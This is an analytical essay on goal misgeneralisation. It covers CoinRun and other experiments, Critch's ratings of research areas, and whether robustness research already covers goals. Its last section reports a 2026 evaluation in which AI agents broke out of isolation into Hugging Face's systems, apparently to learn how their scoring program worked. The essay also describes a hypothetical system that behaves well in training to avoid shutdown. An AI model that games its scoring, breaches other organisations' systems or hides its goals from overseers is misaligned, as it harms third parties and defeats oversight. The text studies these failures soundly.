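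All of this was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that 2019 systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, and that nobody knew whether later systems would.

### The coin at the end of the level

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first explicit demonstration of a trained agent that kept its skills in new conditions but pursued the wrong objective. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. The coin gives the only reward. Robustness of capability and robustness of goal can vary separately in this game:

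| | Goal carries over to new levels | Goal does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability carries over** | Avoids the obstacles and takes the coin | Avoids the obstacles and runs past the coin to the end |
| **Capability does not carry over** | Heads for the coin but dies or gets stuck | Heads for the end but dies or gets stuck |

The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels that all had the coin at the far right. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent handled the unfamiliar obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, sometimes running into the coin by accident.

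The accidents make the failure easy to underestimate. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, which might look like partial success. But a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. (The scoring differed from that of Koch and colleagues, so the results of the two studies are not directly comparable.)

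Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind found even clearer evidence when they replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward hardly changed. An agent that was looking for the coin should have done much worse.

A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed at random in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The agents ran past the coin less often as this share rose, and even 2% helped greatly. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

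Armstrong and colleagues, most of whom worked for or with Aligned AI, tried a different remedy. Their algorithm looked at unlabelled images from the new levels and produced two guesses about what the reward was for, reaching the end or getting the coin. After a person picked the correct guess, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This is an improvement over 59.13%, but the algorithm is proprietary, the company tested it on only one game, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

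A later version of Koch and colleagues' paper suggests that it is too simple to describe the original agent as having a clear goal of reaching the end of the level. One component chose the agent's moves and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases in which it got there, although its estimates were higher just before the wall. The component that chose moves seemed simply to go right, even when this took the agent away from where the estimates were highest. Koch and colleagues used "goal" to mean only a description that helps to predict what an agent does. They did not claim that the agent searched through plans, so CoinRun does not show that Hubinger and colleagues' mesa-optimisers exist.

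### Why a correct specification is not enough

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin, both in training and in the test. Shah and colleagues called this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, a term that Koch and colleagues then adopted. It happens because training evaluates a system only on its behaviour on the training data. On every training level, "get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward, so the reward cannot distinguish between them. Which goal the agent learns depends on chance and on what the network learns most easily.

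The definition has two conditions. The system must behave as if it had a goal other than the intended one, and it must still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, with at most a little adjustment. The second condition excludes systems that merely break down.

One of their examples shows the difference. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it was often accompanied by an expert program that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was an ordinary failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles from one wrong sphere to the next, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It kept following even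 though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

Sometimes the training data even contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. In another of their experiments, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields, which protected it but never earned points. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

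Language models can fail in a similar way without any reinforcement learning. Researchers gave a large model ten examples of dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was.

These results show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledged this, since they had designed many of the examples to produce it. Outside such experiments, it can also be hard to tell whether the specification was correct. They discussed InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be harmless. This might be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice.

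A more capable system with the wrong goal might know that its developers would shut it down if it misbehaved. It would then behave well throughout training, exactly like a system with the right goal, and developers could not tell the two apart from any score on the training data. Shah and colleagues presented this as a hypothetical case, and nothing in their experiments resembles it.

### Critch's ratings

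Andrew Critch, who helped organise the first reliability workshop in 2016, objected to robustness research on different grounds. In "Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety" (2020), he gave ten fields a score out of 10 for how much they helped prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Robustness to unfamiliar data got 1. Interpretability and accountability each got 8, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7.

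Critch gave two reasons for the low score. He expected progress in robustness mainly to help companies deploy more AI faster. He also thought researchers in the field rarely reflected on the structure of society, and so tended to miss the consequences of the technology they were helping to build.

Neither reason concerns systems that learn the wrong goal. Critch also gave only 1 to preference learning, in which a system learns what a person wants, even though it addresses objectives directly. He was more worried about how many systems, companies and institutions would interact, which brings him closer to the sociotechnical critics than to Christiano. His ratings are one researcher's judgement, unsupported by measurements. The first reason is plausible for mild distributional shift, but less so for rare failures that companies have little commercial incentive to prevent.

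### Does robustness already include the goal?

Robustness researchers can reply that goal misgeneralisation is already a robustness failure. The agent does well on its training levels and badly when conditions change, which fits the usual definition. It also counts as a robustness failure under the gridworld test, because the reward is correct. The alignment researchers agree, since Shah and colleagues described goal misgeneralisation as a subproblem of robustness, and Koch and colleagues initially called it a failure of "objective robustness". The 2021 agenda had also proposed tests for competent errors.

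The reply succeeds as a point about definitions, but researchers mostly measured something narrower. A classifier's accuracy under small pixel changes is not evidence about goals, because the classifier does not act. Tests of agents usually reported total reward, and an agent that falls into lava gets the same score as one that runs past the coin. Koch and colleagues noted that earlier work on unfamiliar data had largely failed to separate these two kinds of failure. For example, researchers designed CoinRun to test how well agents generalise to new levels, but they always put the coin at the end. An agent that had learned only to reach the end could score very well for generalisation.

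Low reward can come from an incapable agent or from a capable one with the wrong objective. Koch and colleagues argued that the difference matters because the first can cause only accidents, while the second can do almost unlimited harm. The agent that followed the wrong partner supports their argument, since it did worse than chance. But they underrated accidents, which can be disastrous in a power grid or a weapons system. Christiano had accepted that benign failures might threaten humanity's survival when the stakes were high enough.

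The distinction is also less useful for systems that only classify. Shah and colleagues suggested that a program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background has the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. Researchers on distributional shift had for years described such programs as relying on a misleading pattern, and that description works just as well. Calling the pattern a goal adds to this description only when a system takes a series of actions that lead towards it.

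The remedies overlap as well. Moving the coin in a few training levels is a form of training on varied data, and it has the usual weakness that designers must think of the variation in advance. Shah and colleagues pointed out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic. Alignment proposals also depend on robustness in the narrow sense, because a system can exploit errors in a learned reward. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warned that alignment researchers had often assumed this weakness would disappear as systems improved.

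### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, the AI agents being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It reported in August that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

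If METR is right about the motive, the breach looks more like the CoinRun agent running past the coin than like a classifier confused by noise. The agents were skilled enough to break into a real company, and they used that skill for something OpenAI did not want. This inference rests on METR's account, but it supports the alignment researchers' distinction. Making the agents' hacking skills more reliable in unfamiliar surroundings would probably have made the attack worse.

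The agents' apparent motive fits two explanations. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which the training reward was correct but the agents still learned to care about the scoring program. The other is a faulty specification, in which training rewarded high scores however the agents got them. The first problem calls for more varied training, and the second for a better reward.

Under the broad definition, the breach was also a robustness failure if the agents behaved acceptably in training and then met conditions it had not covered. That description may be true, but it does little to help engineers choose between the two repairs. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems. Effective isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do.
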